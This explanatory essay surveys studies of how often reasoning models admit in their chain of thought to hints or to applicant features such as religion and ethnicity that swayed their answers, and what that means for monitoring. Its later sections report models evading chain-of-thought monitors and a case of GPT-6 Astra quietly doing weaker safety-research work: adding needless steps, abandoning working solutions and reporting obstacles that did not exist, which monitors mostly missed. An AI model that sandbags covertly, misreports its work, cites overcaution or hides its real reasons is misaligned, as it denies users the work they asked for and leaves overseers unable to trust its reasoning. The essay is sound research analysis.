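*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives early figures for models trained to reason at length. Chua and Evans added seven kinds of cue to MMLU questions and examined the answers that switched to the option the cue favoured. When the cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence in 59 percent of those answers. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but not the reasoning training, did so in 7 percent. Reasoning versions of Gemini and Qwen reached 68 and 47 percent, and no model without such training exceeded 13 percent.

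Chua and Evans suggest that ordinary training discourages models from mentioning cues. A second model often rates the whole response, and it may score an honest reference to a cue as a hallucination. R1's training, by contrast, mainly rewarded correct answers. When the researchers had GPT-4o rate pairs of responses, it rated the ones that left out the cue higher, but GPT-4o was only a stand-in for the rating models that companies use.

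The averages mentioned earlier, 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1, come from Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Responses that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for brevity does not explain the omissions. The models also mentioned the hint less often on harder questions.

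In March 2026, *Lie to Me* extended the test to 12 open models and 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size barely predicted the rate. All three studies included DeepSeek-R1.

| Study | Cue | Rate for DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | Professor's opinion | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | Long argument for one option | 34% |
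| Chua and Evans | Black square beside one option | 25% |
| Chua and Evans | User asks "Are you sure?" | Near 0% |
| Anthropic | Average of all hint types | 39% |
| Anthropic | Hints such as an answer obtained by unauthorized access | 19% |
| *Lie to Me* | Average of five hint types, strict judge | 74.8% |
| *Lie to Me* | The same answers, lenient judge | 94.8% |

*Lie to Me* attributes the gap between 39 and 74.8 percent to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Anthropic's prompt about unauthorized access let the model choose whether to use the answer, while the version in *Lie to Me* instructed the model to use it. That difference in wording could easily matter, because a model that follows an instruction has an obvious reason to mention it.

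### What counts as a mention

The last two rows of the table differ only in who judged the answers. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 answers from the 12 models. A search for set phrases found acknowledgements in 74.4 percent of them. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the remaining answers raised this to 82.6 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4, judging alone, found acknowledgements in 69.7 percent. The method also changed how the models ranked, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the combined method and seventh under Claude.

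The methods' results differed most for the professor's hint, where the combined method found acknowledgements in 97.3 percent of answers and Claude in 53.9 percent. The combined method accepted 883 answers that Claude rejected, and Claude accepted 2 that the combined method rejected. In a typical disputed answer, the model mentions that the professor suggested B, then writes that careful analysis also leads to B.

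Young considers both readings defensible, but they suit different purposes. The answers counted here changed to match the hint, so a claim to have reached B independently is probably false. The strict count is therefore the better measure of whether the text states that the hint influenced the answer, while the lenient count is more useful to a monitor who only needs a reason to look further.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe found the same gap within a single model in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026). They hid a suggested answer in a block of metadata above each question. When the final version of OLMo 3 32B followed the suggestion without admitting it, its reasoning still mentioned the metadata 76 percent of the time. For example, it might discuss the question's listed success rate without mentioning the answer printed beside it.

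Studies of bias in realistic tasks add another rule. The next table applies the rules of four studies to a loan assessment that refers to the applicant's religion.

| Study | Repeats the religion from the file | Says religion is not a factor | Says religion affected the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young's keyword search | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Does not count | Counts | Counts |
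| Chua and Evans | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues (below) | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |

Under the rule that Chua and Evans used, the rate of 12.4 percent for religion in lending could only be the same or lower.

Researchers also differ in which parts of a response they read. Many models write a long hidden text, often called thinking, before a short visible answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the two parts separately for words related to the hint in 10,506 responses that gave the hinted wrong answer. Such words appeared in both parts of 32.4 percent of the responses, only in the thinking of 55.4 percent, only in the answer of 0.5 percent, and in neither part of 11.8 percent. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used them in the thinking of 93 percent of its responses and in none of its 819 visible answers.

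The true difference is probably smaller, because the keywords included "source", "pattern", "consistent" and "evaluation", which a text of several thousand words may contain for unrelated reasons. But a rate taken from hidden thinking clearly can't be used to predict what a visible explanation will mention. In their standard hiring prompt, Karvonen and Marks asked for one or two sentences of reasoning, which is closer to a visible answer than to the long texts in these experiments.

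### Switches that the hint did not cause

Articulation rates also depend on how many of the counted answers the feature really influenced. Suppose that 100 answers switch to the hinted option and 24 of them mention the hint. The plain rate is 24 percent. If 40 of the answers would have switched anyway, because the model's answers vary from run to run, only 60 had an influence to report. Assuming that none of the 40 mentioned the hint,

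corrected rate = mentions / (switches − chance switches) = 24 / (100 − 40) = 40 percent.

The assumption matters because models sometimes mention hints that made no difference. If a share *m* of the 40 chance switches mention the hint, the corrected rate among the other 60 is (24 − 40*m*) / 60. If *m* is 0.24, the corrected rate is 24 percent again, and if *m* is 0.6, it is zero. Researchers can estimate *m* from how often the model mentions the hint when its answer stayed the same.

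The correction for chance is usually small for strong hints. Chua and Evans found that their models switched answers 1 to 5 percent of the time without a cue and 10 to 30 percent of the time with one. Dhoot and colleagues start with the share of questions on which a model follows a hint without acknowledging it, then subtract how often the model picks the same option when there is no hint. This too assumes that answers that match the hint by chance never mention it.

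Chance plays a much larger part in hiring and lending. By the earlier calculation, religion decided at least 45 percent of the flips in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, and ethnicity decided at least 61 percent. Gender decided at least 28 percent of the flips in Gemini 2.5 Flash's admissions decisions. Dividing the published articulation rates by these shares gives each model's highest possible rate in the flips the feature decided.

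| Model and feature | Published rate | Highest corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, religion | 12.4% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ethnicity | 1.7% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, gender | 10.9% | 39% |

The corrected figures are uncertain because the shares are uncertain. Gemini's low rate for gender might be no lower than R1's average for hints, but no plausible correction for chance would bring Claude's rate for ethnicity near the laboratory figures.

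### Which influences models name

Cues also differ in how noticeable they are and how reasonable it is to rely on them. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, studied this in models that answer questions about images. One task asked which of two objects, each outlined by a coloured box, was closer to the camera. The researchers made one option more attractive by writing a hint in the question or on the image, marking an option with asterisks, thickening a box, or changing the order of the options or the positions of the objects.

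Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning mentioned written hints more often than hints on the image, and direct hints more often than markings. They almost never mentioned the thickness of a box or whether an object was on the left or right, even when these changed their answers. They were also slightly more likely to mention a bias when it had a larger effect. The other models mentioned biases at a rate close to zero, however strong the bias was.

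Two further tasks used associations that models had picked up in training. In one, the models classified birds as water birds or land birds, and the photograph's background influenced their answers. All of the models acknowledged this influence at significant rates. In the other, they judged whether a celebrity had blond hair, and the celebrity's gender influenced their answers because blond hair is more common among the women in the collection. None of the models acknowledged using gender, though many mentioned it.

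Salience alone cannot explain the difference. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe gender as the subtler cue, but the models wrote about it, so they clearly noticed it. The researchers' other suggestion, that models name influences that seem reasonable to rely on, fits better. A lake behind a bird is fair evidence about the bird, while a person's gender is a poor reason for a judgment about hair that is visible in the picture. However, the researchers did not vary how reasonable a cue was while keeping its visibility fixed, and they acknowledge that they have no theory of why models name some biases more often than others.

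An earlier version of Chua and Evans's study, *Inference-Time-Compute*, likewise speculates that training makes some cues more acceptable to mention than others. For example, citing a professor may be more acceptable than admitting to changing an answer because the user asked "Are you sure?"

However, whether a hint is harmless does not reliably predict whether a model will mention it. *Lie to Me* found that models acknowledged hints presented as answers from unauthorized access 79.4 percent of the time and a professor's opinion 53.9 percent of the time. They least often acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, at 35.5 percent. The paper also cites an experiment with logical puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. In Anthropic's results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the most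 troubling hints more often than usual, while R1 acknowledged them less often. A stolen answer key may prompt a model to discuss the ethics of using it, and so to mention the hint whether or not it decides to use it.

An applicant's ethnicity is easy to notice but hard to defend as a reason for refusing a loan, so on this account models should seldom cite it. Results for Claude Sonnet 4 fit this prediction. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that the model referred to biasing material inserted into school mathematics problems 75 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for GPT-4o. In lending, Claude Sonnet 4 cited ethnicity in only 1.7 percent of the responses where the decision flipped. Its two figures measure different things, though. The 75 percent counts any surface reference, and the inserted material made only 1.2 percent of the model's correct answers wrong, so most of the references probably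 concern material that did not change its answer.

A second comparison suggests that even the ranking of models may not carry over from the laboratory to realistic tasks. Chua and Evans found that a preview version of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, named the professor's cue far more often than the ordinary Qwen model they compared it with. Arcuschin and colleagues ran their loan search on QwQ-32B and on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a similar model without the reasoning training. They removed 97.0 percent of candidate features for QwQ and 97.2 percent for the other model because the model cited them, and both models had the same number of unverbalized biases. The reasoning model therefore showed no advantage here, though this is only one pair of models on one task.

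### Lists that keep only rarely cited features

Arcuschin and colleagues listed only biases with articulation rates under 30 percent, so every rate on their list is low by construction. Suppose a model's articulation rates for its real biases were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. The average would be 50 percent, but a list restricted to rates under 30 percent would average about 15 percent. Someone who compared that 15 percent with a laboratory figure of 39 percent would wrongly conclude that the model mentioned real biases less often than hints, when its average across all its real biases is higher than the laboratory figure.

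Arcuschin and colleagues report that the rates cluster near the two ends of the range, so moving the limit somewhat would change the list little. But the clustering also makes the selection stronger, because the limit separates features the model usually cites from those it hardly ever cites. The search also removed many often-cited features before testing whether they affected decisions, so the results cannot give an average rate for all the features that mattered.

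Selection does not fully explain why models leave biases unmentioned. Karvonen and Marks chose race and gender in advance, without regard to how often models mentioned them, and still found no reasoning that acknowledged either. Their study does not establish a general rate, but it supports the narrower claim that models rarely admit to race or gender bias in hiring, at least under prompts that warn against it.

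Laboratory studies also select their cues and questions. Chua and Evans chose cues that changed answers more often than chance did. Dhoot and colleagues used only questions that the model could usually answer correctly, which roughly halved how often Gemini 2.5 Flash followed their more complicated hints. Both choices make it easier to attribute a changed answer to the hint, but they also make the experiment less like judging borderline applications, where a slight preference is most likely to matter.

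### What the rates imply for monitoring

Some of this evidence suggests that laboratory rates overstate how often models mention the influences that concern an auditor. If a model mentioned a feature in 25 percent of the responses it affected, and each response were independent, an auditor would need to read 11 affected responses to have a 95 percent chance of finding a mention. At 1.7 percent, the auditor would need to read about 175. In the ethnicity test, only about a tenth of the pairs flipped, and someone reading single responses cannot tell which pairs did. If the mentions occurred only in flipped pairs, the auditor would have to read about 1,800 responses.

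Other researchers think the rates make chains of thought look less informative than they are. Bogdan and colleagues argue that a model that can use a hint without any working has no need to write about it, so leaving it out is little evidence that the model would also leave out a complicated plan. Anthropic similarly concedes that its questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought. When it tried training Claude to rely more on its reasoning in difficult mathematics and coding problems, mentions of hints rose at first but levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another.

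This defence is little reassurance to anyone looking for bias, because a model also doesn't need to write out steps to use a sentence about an applicant's religion. By the same argument, we should expect models not to mention it.

We may learn very little from laboratory rates about misconduct that requires extended planning. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that the kind of monitoring Korbak and colleagues propose is more reliable when a model has to write out intermediate steps to carry out the behaviour. They tested this on Gemini models with hints that required a calculation.

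Dhoot and colleagues repeated the test on 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in the metadata. A complex hint gave a rule for working out that answer, such as adding the positions of X and D in the alphabet, counted from zero, and taking the remainder after dividing by 4. In this example, 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 and stands for option C.

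Every model followed simple hints without acknowledging them more often than chance would explain. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the excess fell close to zero for most models. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points, though the researchers tested it with a different kind of complex hint.

These results support monitoring when a task forces a model to write out its working. But a model might ignore a complex hint because it can't decode it silently, or because writing out the calculation makes it less likely to follow the hint, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The judge also applied an easier test to complex hints, checking whether the text performed the calculation rather than whether the model acknowledged that the hint had determined its answer.

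Models also differ in how much they can work out silently. Most needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 hardly needed it. Even when a model could have worked out a complex hint silently, it usually wrote out the steps, and unacknowledged following never exceeded 30 percent for any kind of complex hint. Dhoot and colleagues warn that writing out the steps looks like a habit, which training against a monitor could remove.

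OpenAI reports a similar division for GPT-6 Astra. The model could sometimes evade monitoring when instructed to, and the company thinks the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need less reasoning. OpenAI concludes in its documentation that auditors need techniques beyond examining the chain of thought. Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 paper on monitorability and then a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried by the trend of decreasing CoT monitorability", according to the AI publication Transformer.

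### Weaker work that monitors mostly missed

Doing a job badly takes little planning, so a model may be able to do it without revealing much. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did weaker work on safety research without telling the user. Staff had noticed it adding unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment, according to the report as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

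The researchers measured the pattern with paired coding tasks, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026). The two versions of each task had the same technical content and differed only in names, comments and documentation, which made one look like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 percent in the capabilities version. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

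The reasoning was still informative once the researchers knew what to look for. The gap fell from 6 points to 5 when they excluded open refusals, and to 4.7 when they also excluded responses whose reasoning stated an intention to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points when they excluded every response that expressed even a brief ethical doubt. A monitor looking for a decision to underperform would therefore have missed most of the effect, but recording passing doubts would have given a useful warning.

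The doubts may not have caused the weaker work, because something else about the same tasks could have. Removing those responses may also have removed the tasks that the model found most objectionable. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to hinder safety research and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Like the loan experiments, the comparison establishes an average difference but does not establish that the model held back in any particular session. Unlike in the loan experiments, the model could have had a legitimate reason to decline, since the purpose of a project can be one, so its fault was appearing to help fully when it was not.

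### What to report with an articulation rate

An articulation rate is hard to interpret without several other facts about the experiment:

- The feature's exact wording, how far it shifted the answers, and whether the prompt told the model to use or ignore it.
- How the researchers decided that a feature had influenced an answer, and how often answers changed without it.
- Whether they read hidden reasoning, a company's summary of it, or the visible answer.
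- What counted as a mention, with the judge's full instructions and its agreement with people.
- How often the model mentioned the feature when it made no difference.
- Whether they dropped any features because the model cited them too often or too rarely.

Young also recommends using at least two judges and publishing the range of their results, such as 69.7 to 82.6 percent. How often a model mentions features that made no difference matters too, because some models mention almost everything. If a model mentions a hint in 60 percent of the answers the hint changed and 55 percent of the answers it didn't, a mention is almost no evidence that the hint influenced the answer. Chua and Evans checked for this and found that reasoning models still did better than the others on a score that penalises such false alarms.

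A careful report on religion in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions would give the average effect of 3.7 points and add that religion decided at least 45 percent of the flips, with a range of about 30 to 61 percent. It would also state that 12.4 percent of the responses in those flips cited religion, including any that dismissed it, and that the study would not have listed the bias if this figure had been above 30 percent. Because of that cutoff, the figure does not measure the model's openness in general.

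An articulation rate cannot reveal a bias that the chains of thought never mention. Auditors can find such a bias by changing one feature of the input and comparing the decisions, which is why Arcuschin and colleagues recommend these tests as a complement to reading chains of thought. The tests cover only the features that a person or model has chosen to vary, but reading can suggest others. For example, a few remarks about an applicant's accent or neighbourhood would give an auditor a reason to build pairs of applications that differ in those details. If the decisions then shift, the texts from the flipped pairs can show which stated reasons also changed.
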